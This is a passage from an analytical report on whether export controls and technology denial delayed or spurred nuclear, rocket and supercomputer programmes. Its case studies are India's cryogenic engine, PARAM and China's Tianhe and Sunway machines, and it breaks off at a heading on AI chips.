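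Most of the direct evidence on how such threats worked comes from Taiwan and South Korea. When Taiwanese officials met in 1977 to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme, most thought Taiwan had to comply, because reactors would soon supply half of its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel, according to Miller's 2017 article. South Korea faced similar American threats, and Canada warned that it would withhold power reactors unless the Koreans gave up a planned reprocessing plant. Both governments ended their weapons programmes in the late 1970s.

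Both also relied on American military protection, which probably mattered at least as much as the fuel. Both had already begun weapons work, so they are better evidence that a threat can end a programme than that it can prevent one from starting.

Argentina reacted to American pressure in almost the opposite way, by building an enrichment plant. Its power stations did not need American fuel, so it had less to lose. A threat to withhold supplies seems to work best on a country that cannot do without them. Carrying out the threat removes the leverage, which may be why Washington had so little influence over India and Pakistan after it cut off their supplies.

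Political scientists have mostly accepted that the threat of sanctions deterred some governments, but they question how much of the restraint was due to that threat. *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019) discusses the book in which Miller developed the argument. In the roundtable, Julia Macdonald observes that suppliers were tightening their export controls in the same years, which makes the effects of sanctions and export controls hard to separate. Andrew Coe thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which restrained its allies as the United States did.

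Macdonald's objection is important for judging technology denial because Congress passed its sanctions laws within a few years of the suppliers' first meetings in London. A government that dropped its plans in 1979 may have feared losing American aid, expected nobody to sell it the equipment, or both. Miller's statistics can show that fewer countries started weapons programmes after the mid-1970s, but not how much of the decline each policy caused.

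### Power reactors and the bomb

Miller asked in 2017 whether countries with nuclear power are more likely to seek nuclear weapons. His main sample has 6,198 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1954 and 2000. He counts a country as having an energy programme if it had a power reactor operating or under construction. The table gives his main comparisons, some of which use other periods or smaller samples.

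| Measure | With an energy programme | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Countries seeking weapons that acquired them | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| American assessments that underestimated a weapons programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| Years of weapons work in which the country faced US sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

In the first row, the risk of starting a weapons programme is more than twice as high for countries with nuclear power, but the percentages are based on only about fifteen new weapons programmes in the whole sample. Four of those were in countries with power reactors, including Iran, whose reactor project was dormant when its weapons work began. Countries with reactors also tend to be richer and more industrialised. After Miller adjusts for that, the odds of starting a weapons programme are about 1.4 times as high for countries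 with an energy programme, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Having basic heavy industry multiplies the odds by about seven.

He ran nine versions of the main analysis, and none produced a statistically reliable effect in either direction. He concedes that with so few cases, his tests could miss a real effect. This shortage affects the whole field. By his count, researchers have proposed more than thirty significant predictors of nuclear proliferation, a large number for so few programmes.

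Miller explains the weak link by arguing that foreign-supplied reactors make a weapons programme technically easier but politically harder. Inspectors and intelligence agencies watch a country with reactors more closely, and it has more to lose from sanctions. The intelligence figures only partly support this explanation. American analysts underestimated countries with power reactors less often, but overestimated them far more often, in 48% of assessments compared with 15% for countries without them. The analysts seem to have been more worried about countries with power reactors without being much better informed. The figures also cover only declassified assessments.

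If Miller is right, a supplier that refuses to sell reactors gives up some of its ability to monitor and influence the buyer, which is a reason to prefer conditional sales to a complete ban. This does not imply that a ban would lead the buyer to develop its own technology sooner.

### Iraq and Libya

Iraq and Libya both spent years trying to enrich uranium for weapons, and neither produced a bomb.

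Iraq's secret nuclear effort grew after Israel bombed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor, in June 1981. Kemp thinks the attack strengthened Iraq's ambitions and pushed it towards enriching uranium at home. Iraq's largest enrichment project used a method that the United States had relied on in the Second World War and later abandoned. Iraqi engineers built much of the equipment themselves, using imported industrial goods and machine tools, but they produced only small quantities of enriched uranium, far below weapons grade.

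Iraq also had its own centrifuge project before foreigners helped. According to Kemp's chapter in Sokolski's book, the useful help came from experienced German engineers, not from Khan, who had also offered Iraq his technology. Iraq had worked on home-grown enrichment for ten years, but after invading Kuwait in August 1990 it turned to imported fuel for its first bomb. It rushed to extract weapons material from research-reactor fuel that it had bought from France and the Soviet Union under inspection. The Gulf War stopped this a few months later.

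The CIA had misread the programme. In 1983 it reported that it could identify no weapons programme in Iraq, and that a weapons capability in the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor. Miller thinks Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon when the war interrupted the programme. If so, losing the reactor may have led Iraq towards a capability it would otherwise have sought less vigorously. But an air strike is a much stronger provocation than a refused export licence, and nobody knows what Iraq would have achieved with an inspected French reactor.

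Libya depended far more on purchases. Its own centrifuge work, begun in the 1980s, achieved little, and in the late 1990s it turned to Khan's network and ordered thousands of machines. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, Libya had assembled only small test groups of centrifuges, much of the equipment was still in crates, and by its own account it had enriched no uranium. Kemp attributes the decision to sanctions relief, some help with peaceful nuclear work and better relations with the West.

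Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that poor management explains such failures better than denial does. Rulers who govern through personal loyalty tend to interfere with their scientists, set impossible deadlines and punish people who report bad news. Engineers then hide problems or compete for favour, and the project stalls even if it has money and equipment. In his article *Botching the Bomb*, published the same year, he counted seven countries that started weapons projects before 1970. All seven succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of ten that started later, only three had succeeded, and they took about 17 years.

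Libya is good evidence for Hymans's argument, because a country that lacked only equipment should have done better once the equipment arrived. The test is imperfect, since export controls forced Libya to buy from smugglers, who sent incomplete and unreliable goods. Kemp also blames internal institutions for Libya's failure, and possibly Iraq's, and thinks controls can make such weaknesses worse. A badly run programme may lose years over a missing part that a well-run one could work around.

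Hymans's figures show that weapons projects began to take longer and fail more often at about the time suppliers organised their controls, which fits the view that denial worked equally well. But the later projects also included more countries with weak institutions, and most governments had by then joined the NPT, which gave them a reason to work in secret. Comparing averages cannot separate these causes.

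### What the comparisons leave unmeasured

The evidence is strongest for deterrence. Miller's statistics and the Taiwanese and South Korean records make it likely that the prospect of punishment kept some governments from seeking weapons or persuaded them to stop. It is not known how many of them would have gone ahead if suppliers' refusal to sell had been the only obstacle.

The studies agree more about whether denial delayed programmes than about how long the delay was. Kroenig's result implies that countries without sensitive help were less likely to succeed, and the hurdle Jenkins describes slowed programmes down. The official estimate of two years for Pakistan is still one of the few attempts to put a number on the delay. Kemp reports how long programmes took without help, but does not compare them with programmes in similar countries that could buy what they wanted.

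Nobody has measured well whether denial led countries to develop their own nuclear technology faster, partly because the statistical studies record only whether a country sought or acquired nuclear weapons. The claim that denial backfires is usually about indigenous capability. These studies would count South Korea as a country that gave up seeking nuclear weapons and India as one that acquired them, though both learned to build power reactors.

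A proper test of whether refusals pushed countries to build their own technology would need three dates for each country: when it decided to develop the technology, when suppliers refused to provide it, and when a home-built plant was running routinely. It would also need comparable countries that no supplier refused. Even then, there might be only a few dozen cases, and the countries that suppliers refused were often the ones that most wanted to be independent of foreign suppliers.

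## India's cryogenic rocket engine

India's cryogenic rocket engine is a rare case in which records give all three dates needed to test whether denial pushed a country to build its own technology. Indian engineers began work on a cryogenic engine in 1971, Russia backed out of teaching them to make a proven design in 1993, and an Indian-built engine first worked in flight in January 2014. The denial was also unusually narrow, since Russia kept selling India finished engines and withheld only the know-how.

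### What the engine does, and whether it suits a missile

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen. Oxygen liquefies at −183°C and hydrogen at −253°C, and pumps turning about 40,000 times a minute have to feed them to the engine, according to *Indigenous Cryogenic Engine and Stage* by the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO), the government's space agency.

Hydrogen is worth this trouble because it gives more push per kilogram than other common rocket fuels. Communications satellites usually work in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, where they stay above one spot on the equator. To start climbing there from low orbit, a spacecraft must gain about 2.4 km per second. A hydrogen stage burns roughly 42% of its starting mass to do that, compared with about 55% for a stage using propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures. The propellant mass saved can go into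 a heavier satellite.

India's PSLV rocket can send only about one tonne towards geostationary orbit, but the country's communications satellites weighed two tonnes. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, it was clear by about 1982 that the cheapest solution was to replace the PSLV's top two stages with a single cryogenic one. The resulting rocket is the GSLV.

The United States objected that the technology could help India build long-range missiles. It worried less about the engines than about the know-how that came with them, and skill in joining rocket stages is useful for missiles too. The engine itself is poorly suited to missiles, as critics such as The Wire Science point out, because preparing a cryogenic stage takes days and a missile has to be ready at short notice. Early American and Soviet long-range missiles used liquid oxygen with kerosene, and both countries replaced them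 with missiles that could stand fuelled.

This argument hardly mattered under the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), because its strictest rules cover any engine with a total impulse (thrust multiplied by burn time) of at least 1,100 kilonewton-seconds. This engine produces 73.5 kilonewtons for 720 seconds, which gives a total impulse of about 53,000 kilonewton-seconds.

### A home project gives way to an import

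The seven-person team of 1971 built a small engine that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, but ISRO closed the project a few years later to concentrate on Viking, a French engine that used conventional propellants and whose technology ISRO was acquiring. In the mid-1970s Viking's manufacturer also offered ISRO its hydrogen engine technology for 10 million rupees. ISRO declined, apparently because it did not want to divert engineers from Viking. When ISRO asked about the technology a decade later, the price was 10 billion rupees.

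ISRO had by then revived its own work. It began testing a small engine with one tonne of thrust in 1987 and planned a 12-tonne one. It estimated that a full-size engine would take 15 years to develop at home but six with imported technology, so it looked for a seller. Japan refused, talks with the United States failed, and India's finance ministry rejected the French price. In the Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Engine* (2000), the government gave cost and export controls as its reasons for not pursuing the American and French proposals.

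In January 1991 ISRO signed a contract with Glavkosmos, the Soviet Union's commercial space agency, for 2.35 billion rupees, then about $128 million. Glavkosmos would supply two finished stages by 1995 and the technology to make more in India. The aim was to have the GSLV in five years, according to Lok Sabha's *Cryogenic Rocket Engines from Russia* (1993). Two months before the contract, the government had approved the GSLV with the Indian 12-tonne engine. S. Ramakrishnan, a senior ISRO engineer, recalled in Frontline's *Russian route* (2014) that ISRO abandoned development of that engine once it had signed. Tests of some parts went on until 2000.

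ISRO had reason to expect sanctions, because in November 1990 the United States had changed its law to provide for them against organisations that broke the MTCR's rules. S. Chandrashekar, who worked in ISRO's launch vehicle office, thought sanctions were inevitable and doubted that the Soviet Union could resist American pressure. "But no one in ISRO was willing to listen to me", he later said, as quoted in The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026).

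### Sanctions and a smaller deal

On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed a two-year ban on licensed exports to ISRO and Glavkosmos, imports from them and government contracts with them. The US State Department's *US Sanctions Imposed on Russian, Indian Space Groups* (1992) records an offer to consider a waiver if the two organisations ended the deal. The Indian government told parliament that the sanctions had only a "minimal impact" on its space programme.

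Pressure on Russia mattered far more. Russia had inherited the contract when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, and it was short of money. The United States offered it $400 million of work on a space station and permission to launch foreign satellites commercially. According to India Environment Portal's *Russia`s selfish volte face* (1993), Yuri Koptev, head of the Russian Space Agency, told a parliamentary hearing that good relations with the United States would bring in about $600 million, against $350 million from India. He added that cancelling the contract would remove a potential competitor in the launch business. The $350 million figure is well above the contract price and may include later orders he hoped for.

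In July 1993 Russia agreed to freeze the transfer. The American negotiator, Lynn Davis, did not object to the sale of a few finished engines, calling it "not something for the United States to have a strong view about" (Scherr, *US, Russia Agree on MTCR Guidelines*, 1993). Under the revised contract, Russia would supply four flight stages and two models for ground work at the original price, and ISRO ordered three more stages at $3 million each (Lok Sabha, *Supply of Cryogenic Engines*, 1995). India had paid 3.92 billion rupees for all seven flight stages by August 2010 (Lok Sabha, *Import of Cryogenic Engines*, 2010). Part of the increase in cost came from a switch to payment in dollars.

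Accounts differed on how much know-how India had already received. Davis said there had been no "serious" transfer. Glavkosmos said about 80% had been transferred, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, while an American diplomat insisted that India could not complete an engine without the rest. U. R. Rao, ISRO's chairman, said publicly that India could build the engine by 1997 with the drawings and data it had, but his scientists privately said it would take at least ten years. It took twenty, so either Glavkosmos exaggerated or the remaining 20% was the difficult part.

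### Twenty years to a working copy

In April 1994 the Indian government approved a project to build a stage to the Russian specifications. The budget was 3.36 billion rupees ($108 million, according to The Moscow Times' *India Boasts Capability*), and the first stage was due in 1998–99. The first engine caught fire on the test stand in February 2000, after 13.7 seconds. An engine test succeeded in February 2002, and a complete stage ran for its full 720 seconds in November 2007. On the first flight, in April 2010, the hydrogen pump malfunctioned and the launch failed. The second flight, on 5 January 2014, put a satellite of almost two tonnes into the planned orbit.

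ISRO flew the GSLV with imported Russian stages in the meantime. The results in the table come from the Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Management of Launch Services* (2016).

| GSLV launch | Cryogenic stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | Russian | Success |
| May 2003 | Russian | Success |
| September 2004 | Russian | Success |
| July 2006 | Russian | Failure |
| September 2007 | Russian | Success |
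| April 2010 | Indian | Failure |
| December 2010 | Russian | Failure |
| January 2014 | Indian | Success |
| August 2015 | Indian | Success |

Frontline counts only two successes among the six flights with Russian stages, partly because the Russian engine underperformed on the first flight. It blames the Russian stage for two of the four failures and Indian booster rockets for the other two.

The Indian stage has done better since. The GSLV had flown 18 times by July 2025, according to the exam-coaching site Legacy IAS, so twelve flights had used Indian stages. Two of those twelve failed, in 2010 and August 2021, both because of the cryogenic stage.

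ISRO copied a Russian design for its cryogenic stage, at first using special materials bought from Russia. A German company set up a hydrogen plant, Glavkosmos helped to build the fuelling system at the launch site, and ISRO imported the equipment for joining the walls of the engine's combustion chamber. The Vivekananda International Foundation, an Indian think tank, was therefore wrong to write that ISRO had built the stage "virtually from scratch". Indian engineers did redesign several components, and they got up to 27% more thrust from the engine than the Russian version produced. By July 2014 they had eleven such engines, according to Press Release Watch's *ISRO working on higher thrust cryogenic* (2014).

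### The engine India designed itself

India's heaviest rocket, the LVM3 (originally GSLV Mark III), uses a larger engine, the CE20, which produces 20 tonnes of thrust compared with 7.5 for the Russian design. The rocket can send about four tonnes towards geostationary orbit.

Both the CE20 and the Russian engine burn some of their propellant to drive the pumps. The Russian engine feeds the resulting gas into the main chamber, which wastes less propellant but makes the parts depend on one another. The CE20 discards the gas, so engineers could test the pumps and other parts separately before assembling the engine. ISRO had chosen the same arrangement for the 12-tonne engine it dropped after the Glavkosmos contract. The Russian deal still influenced the CE20, whose chamber is made by the Russian method rather than the one Indian researchers had developed.

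The CE20 first flew in June 2017, and in 2023 it helped send the Chandrayaan-3 lander to the Moon. ISRO is now developing a much bigger engine for the LVM3 that burns kerosene with liquid oxygen, the combination its first team tried in the 1970s, according to IANS's *India has achieved self-reliance in space transportation systems*.

### With the full transfer

The GSLV was behind schedule before sanctions were imposed. According to Down To Earth's *Rocket row will delay space plan*, planners in 1984–85 expected its first launch in 1991, but by 1991–92 they expected it in 1995–96. It flew in April 2001, using a finished stage that Russia had never refused to sell. Renegotiating the contract accounts for perhaps a year or two of that delay. An Indian-built engine could therefore hardly have flown before about 2000, even if India had received all the know-how.

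India's experience with the Viking engine suggests that it might have taken longer. France willingly transferred that technology under a 1974 agreement. ISRO tested its first Indian-built version in 1985 and first flew one in 1993, though the flight also had to wait for the rocket. A cryogenic engine is harder to make than Viking. A reasonable guess is that with the full transfer, an Indian-built stage would have worked in flight between 2003 and 2009, and that denial therefore delayed India by roughly five to ten years.

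ISRO's decision to import looks worse when compared with developing the engine at home from the start. In the late 1980s, ISRO estimated that home development would take 15 years, which would have produced an engine in about 2003. That estimate was probably optimistic, as ISRO's schedules usually were, but development could have run years late and still finished before 2014. Instead, ISRO dropped its own design for one that depended on a supplier open to American pressure, and India lost time when the United States applied that pressure.

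Technology denial probably made India more likely to design its own engine, though not necessarily earlier, since copying the Russian engine occupied many of the same people. India might have designed the CE20 anyway, because it had planned an engine of its own before the contract and the Russian one was too small for four-tonne satellites. But with trade open, ISRO might well have bought again. Gopal Raj, a historian of the programme, describes an "import culture" among ISRO's liquid-engine specialists, and a Russian supplier later told Frontline that it was ready to sell India a ten-tonne engine.

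Some of the delay had nothing to do with suppliers. In late 1994 police in Kerala arrested Nambi Narayanan, who led ISRO's cryogenic work, on charges of selling rocket secrets. Federal investigators found the charges false in 1996, and in 2018 India's Supreme Court awarded him compensation. Narayanan believes the case delayed the engine by many years, and it did remove the project's leader within months after the project was approved. But ISRO successfully tested its small engine in November 1995, and the fire of 2000 and the pump failure of 2010 came much later. Narayanan has also suspected that American intelligence was involved, which would make the case part of the technology denial, but nobody has published proof.

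Money was also tight. The GSLV had priority, with almost half of India's 1995–96 space budget going to its development, but the whole budget was only $330 million, according to FlightGlobal. ISRO's test facilities were not ready in time, and it had to pay for extra stage tests in Russia.

### A spur, or two decades of lost launches

ISRO's leaders credit the engine to persistence. After the 2014 flight, ISRO's chairman, K. Radhakrishnan, praised Rao for deciding in 1992 that India should have its own engine, according to Business Standard's *GSLV-D5 launch puts India in 'cryo club'*. Goswami also applies his argument about denial to India's space programme and makes the same concession about delay and cost.

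Others in India argue that the United States deprived the country of two decades of commercial launches. Organiser's *How US sabotaged Indai's space programme* (2023) is a partisan version of this argument. Koptev's remark about removing a competitor shows that commercial motives played at least some part on the Russian side.

The auditors' figures suggest a smaller loss. Between 2000 and 2015 India paid 43.7 billion rupees to have twelve geostationary satellites launched on European rockets. Ten of them weighed more than 2.5 tonnes, the most the GSLV was ever meant to carry. ISRO did not run out of engines either. Two of the seven Russian stages were still unused in August 2010, and one never flew. The GSLV's failures hindered launch sales more than the lack of Indian-built stages did, and the full transfer would not have fixed the Indian boosters.

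After that, the late engine did contribute to delays of six to seven years for three communications satellites, which together cost 6.1 billion rupees. The auditors blamed ISRO for planning the satellites around a stage that had not yet flown. ISRO's parent department replied that it had also been changing the satellites. There may have been a larger indirect cost. If the LVM3 had arrived five years sooner, in mid-2012, it could have carried four of the ten heavy satellites that went to Europe for launch.

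In 1993 American officials raised the possibility of space cooperation if India followed the MTCR's rules. India joined the regime in June 2016, after its own cryogenic stage had flown successfully twice. Membership does not entitle India to buy rocket technology from anyone, and it commits India to limit its own sales as other members do.

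## Supercomputers denied to India and China

In the mid-1980s India wanted an American supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States worried that it could also be used to design nuclear weapons or break codes, and that its technology might reach the Soviet Union, India's main arms supplier. Thirty years later the United States had similar worries about China. Both cases resemble the later controls on AI chips, because the buyer decides what a powerful computer is used for.

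### The Cray that India got, and the ones it did not

By December 1986 the United States and India had been deadlocked for a year over the sale of an American supercomputer, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. Washington had wanted Americans to operate the computer and make surprise inspections, which India considered an infringement of its sovereignty. Washington reportedly dropped both demands that month. India also insisted on the latest models and had shown interest in a Japanese one.

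India asked for an X-MP/24, a two-processor machine from Cray Research, the leading American manufacturer, but in October 1987 it accepted the single-processor X-MP/14 for $20 million (Los Angeles Times, *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*). No other developing country had received clearance to buy one. An Indian minister told parliament that the two models used identical processors and differed only in capacity (Rajya Sabha, *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U.S.A*, 1987). India signed the contract on 5 May 1988, according to another parliamentary answer (Rajya Sabha, 1988).

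India promised to use the computer only to study the monsoon and other weather, according to JTA's *U.S. Refusing to Allow Sales of Supercomputers to Israel*. Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996) reports that the United States kept the machine under its direct security until 1994. The conditions had some effect. In 1992 the Times of India complained that engineers working on a fighter aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles had been turned away from the machine, according to a 1993 newspaper article by Stuart Auerbach, reprinted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted a Cray XMP-EA SN1205 before delivery* (2021).

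Auerbach wrote mainly about a second Cray supercomputer, which the company built for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials argued for two years over how to prevent its use for weapons, and India withdrew from the purchase in December 1992. By then the $10 million machine was out of date and nobody else wanted it.

### PARAM and parallel design

The Cray relied on very fast, custom-designed processors. The U.S. House Select Committee compared this type of machine to an assembly line, because each processor passes long lists of numbers through a series of stages. India had no industry that could make such processors.

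A parallel computer instead divides a job among many modest processors. In weather forecasting, for example, each processor can calculate one patch of the map and exchange results with the processors handling neighbouring patches. India decided in 1987 to build a parallel computer, and in August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with a three-year budget of about $12 million. Patnaik, in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*, attributes the decision both to the delays in getting the Cray and to confidence that Indian scientists could do the work.

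This is good evidence that a supplier's reluctance helped to start a programme. But C-DAC's own history, *Supercomputing in India*, oversimplifies by saying that the sale "is denied". The United States refused the larger model, but India had signed for the smaller one three months before C-DAC began work. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study of computer export controls, reports that Indian engineers had also built a four-processor computer in 1986.

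C-DAC had a 64-processor prototype in about two years and delivered the 256-processor PARAM 8000 in mid-1991, on time and within budget. India's reactors, heavy-water plants and rocket engine had all been years late. C-DAC probably avoided such delays mainly because it could buy the hardest part. "Only the chips were imported", Patnaik writes, and the rest was Indian, including the software. The chip was the transputer, a British processor with built-in links to other processors. Geospatial World points out that the American embargo did not cover it.

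By early 1992 C-DAC had found the transputer too weak and added the i860, a commercially available processor from the American company Intel. Intel was selling parts for a substitute while the US government held up the sale of a finished computer.

### What 256 processors could do

Engineers measure the speed of these machines in flops, or arithmetic operations per second. Each transputer had a theoretical maximum of 4.25 million flops (megaflops), so 256 of them could in theory exceed a billion flops, or one gigaflops. On real work, PARAM 8000 reached between 100 and 200 megaflops, 10–20% of its theoretical maximum.

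Some of this loss is hard to avoid in parallel computing, because processors wait for data from one another and some steps cannot be divided among them. If 5% of a job has to run on a single processor, 256 processors finish it only about 19 times as fast as one, and no number of processors could make it 20 times as fast. Scientists also had to rewrite programs designed for a single processor. C-DAC put more than 300 person-years into its first machines and wrote over a million lines of code.

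PARAM was still useful. An eight-processor version processed a satellite radar image in 40 minutes, compared with eight hours on an older computer. India's rocket engineers also used PARAM, and no foreign government could set conditions on what they calculated. A supplier that refused to sell a computer therefore also gave up the kind of control that had kept missile engineers off the weather service's Cray.

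Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade affairs for Cray, told Auerbach that the American government had "essentially created competition" for its own industry. PARAM had 14 buyers by March 1993, including universities in Canada, Britain and Germany. It cost about $350,000, compared with $10 million for a basic Cray. Gary Milhollin, the export specialist who had questioned India's heavy-water supplies, thought the outcome vindicated the policy, arguing that a country's ability to make a pistol was no reason to sell it an assault rifle.

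Milhollin was right that PARAM could not match the best Crays. The timing is a problem for Kjaer's explanation, because PARAM 8000 was running more than a year before the second Cray sale collapsed, so only the earlier dispute could have prompted it. Cheap parallel machines were coming anyway. By 1995 nearly all large parallel computers used processors developed for ordinary workstations, according to Goodman and colleagues. Without the Cray dispute, India would probably have built something similar within a few years, though perhaps with less money and urgency.

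India resumed importing supercomputers once it could. According to The Washington Post's *Made in America* (1998), an American company shipped a supercomputer to the same institute in Bangalore in 1996. Cray returned to the Indian market that year, which alarmed local developers.

India fell behind despite PARAM's early success. In 2015 the government launched the National Supercomputing Mission to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers. Goswami counts 37 machines with about 50% Indian content and a combined speed of about 40 petaflops (a petaflops is a million gigaflops), less than half the speed a single Chinese machine reached in 2016. AIRAWAT, one of India's best-placed machines, ranked 75th in the world in 2023.

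### Intel's processors and Tianhe-2

China had much more experience building supercomputers when the United States refused it processors. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha began work on a Cray-style machine in 1978, when CoCom restricted computer sales to communist countries, and completed it in 1983. Thirty years later, NUDT's Tianhe-2 topped the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest computers, at 33.9 petaflops. Like PARAM, it used foreign processors, in this case Intel's, connected by a network its designers had built themselves.

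The Chinese supercomputer used about 80,000 Intel chips, and its owners planned an upgrade that would take it past 110 petaflops, according to Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*. The upgrade depended on Intel's newest accelerators, chips that do most of the arithmetic under the direction of a main processor. In August 2014 the US Commerce Department told Intel that it needed a licence to ship them. Intel told The Register (2015) that it applied for one and was refused.

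On 18 February 2015 the US Department of Commerce added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin to the Entity List. Some accounts count the university as a fourth centre. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) explains that two Tianhe supercomputers were believed to be used in "nuclear explosive activities". Licence applications for the four Chinese institutions would be reviewed case by case, a milder policy than the presumption of denial for the seven other names added that day, but Intel had already been refused a licence.

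### When work on the Chinese chips began

In June 2016 a new Chinese machine, Sunway TaihuLight, became the world's fastest supercomputer at 93 petaflops. Its processor, the SW26010, was also Chinese. Lafayette, in *National Supercomputing Centre and Sunway TaihuLight*, is one of many who link the home-grown chip to import restrictions.

The 2015 decision cannot have started the Shenwei series, which includes TaihuLight's chip and dates back to at least 2006, according to WikiChip's *SunWay*. An earlier member of the series, the SW1600, powered the BlueLight supercomputer in 2011. *Shenwei-26010* (Hu, Ke and colleagues, 2021) describes the new chip as based on the SW1600, and TOP500's *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine* dates its development to the five years after BlueLight. The centre in Wuxi that houses TaihuLight was not on the 2015 list. Older restrictions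 may have encouraged the Shenwei programme, but it continued through years when other Chinese centres were buying tens of thousands of Intel processors.

Denial more plausibly influenced the Matrix-2000, the accelerator that NUDT fitted to Tianhe-2 in place of Intel's. The Next Platform's *China Arms Upgraded Tianhe-2A Hybrid Supercomputer* (2017) states that the chip "came into being because" the United States halted Intel's shipments. But an earlier report in The Next Platform describes NUDT presenting the chip's specifications in mid-2015, about five months after the listing. NUDT had by then worked on chips of this type for several years, and HPCwire's *China's Dark Horse Supercomputing Chip* (2012) reported that it was also developing its own processor by January 2012. NUDT most likely began work on the accelerator before the ban and sped it up afterwards.

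| | PARAM 8000 | TaihuLight | Upgraded Tianhe-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 1991 | 2016 | 2017 |
| Processors | British | Chinese | Intel, with Chinese accelerators |
| Known earlier work | Four-processor computer, 1986 | Shenwei series, 2006 | NUDT's own processor, by 2012 |
| Theoretical maximum | 1 gigaflops | 125 petaflops | 95 petaflops |

The American computer scientist Jack Dongarra called the Matrix-2000 an impressive result. He estimated that NUDT had taken about two years to replace Intel's older accelerator with one roughly equal to Intel's latest, according to HPCwire's *China's Tianhe-2A Will Use Proprietary Accelerator, Boast 94 Petaflops Peak* (2017). The upgraded machine still used 35,584 Intel main processors.

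The refusal probably delayed the upgrade by about a year and a half. The owners had hoped to install Intel's accelerators in time for the November 2015 ranking, and the Chinese ones were due to be fully working two years later, in November 2017. Intel did not launch its chip until mid-2016, so part of that delay would have happened anyway. The machine also ended up about 14% slower than planned. But China probably got a working accelerator sooner than it otherwise would have, and NUDT might never have used it in a leading machine if Intel's had been available.

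### Speed on the test and speed at work

The TOP500 ranks computers by their speed on Linpack, a test in which they solve a very large set of equations. A processor can reuse each number many times after fetching it from memory, so fast arithmetic raises the score. TaihuLight reached 74% of its theoretical maximum speed.

Another test, HPCG, is closer to a wide range of scientific simulations. Processors use each number only a few times before moving to another, so they are idle much of the time until more data arrives. According to the ranking data in *Sunway TaihuLight* (2019), the machine reached 0.48 petaflops on HPCG, less than 0.4% of its maximum. Every supercomputer does far worse on HPCG than on Linpack. But Tianhe-2, with its original Intel chips, had scored higher than TaihuLight on HPCG despite being little more than a third as fast on Linpack.

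insideHPC's *China Leads TOP500 with Home-grown Technology* (2016) attributes the weakness to too little memory and a limited connection between processors. Each chip had 260 processing cores and only 32 gigabytes of memory to share among them. TaihuLight was not wasteful with electricity, and did more arithmetic per watt on Linpack than any other leading machine of its day. Its low efficiency was in how much of its arithmetic power many scientific users could actually use.

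The ranking also did not reflect the work needed on software. NUDT had to provide an operating system, compilers and mathematical libraries for the Matrix-2000, and users then had to adapt their programs to it. The Next Platform described software as a much bigger question than the hardware. Intel's customers could share such work with users around the world, but few people were available to write software for a chip used in one or two Chinese centres.

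### Where the chips were made

SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, made the Shenwei chips in China, according to WikiChip. NUDT told Dongarra that the Matrix-2000 was also made in China but would not disclose the manufacturing process. If both accounts are right, these chips were made domestically, as PARAM's never were, although the factories used imported equipment.

The United States then extended its controls to the organisations behind the substitutes. In June 2019 it listed the computer maker Sugon and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List and Revision of an Entry* (2019) names them, with NUDT, as the leaders of China's effort to build computers that can perform a billion billion operations a second. In April 2021 the United States added the Wuxi centre, three other supercomputing centres and three chip organisations,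 including the Shanghai centre that designs Shenwei processors (Bureau of Industry and Security (2021)).

These listings made it harder for the designers to get American software and components, but did not by themselves stop a Chinese factory from making the chips. Stopping that required controls on the factory's equipment, which became a central part of American policy from 2022.

It has since become hard to tell how well the Chinese machines perform. TaihuLight ranked 24th in the world in November 2025, still with the same entry as in 2016. Lockwood, in *Sunway TaihuLight*, thinks its operators may have upgraded it with a newer Shenwei chip in 2021, or that the newer system may be a separate machine. Either way, the ranking understates what China has.

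### How far design can replace better chips

Goodman and colleagues found that Russia, China and India all turned to parallel computers to make up for weak chip industries. The Soviet Union started in the early 1960s and tried many designs, but few became machines that ordinary users could work with. The most powerful Soviet machine to enter series production came in the mid-1980s and combined ten processors to reach 94 megaflops. India started much later and passed that speed within about three years, using British chips. Clever design could make up for the lack of the best processors, but it was much less effective without a supply of decent ones.

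This also limited what suppliers could control. Goodman and colleagues argued that a computer is impossible to control in practice if it is small, cheap, easy to upgrade and sold in large numbers through dealers. In 1995 they estimated that the power of the best uncontrollable machines would increase by a factor of three to four before the end of the decade. A follow-up study, CISAC's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, concluded that hardware controls were still viable but much weaker than before.

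The 2015 refusal was easier to enforce because it concerned tens of thousands of specialised chips for a few known customers. They could not have made up the loss simply by connecting more ordinary processors, because each addition needs power and a faster network, and leaves more processors waiting for data. TaihuLight used powerful processors rather than large numbers of weak ones. Each could perform about three trillion operations a second, roughly as many as Intel's accelerator. China could replace Intel's chips in 2016 and 2017 mainly because its engineers had spent about a decade learning to design their own.

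## AI chips and China since 2022

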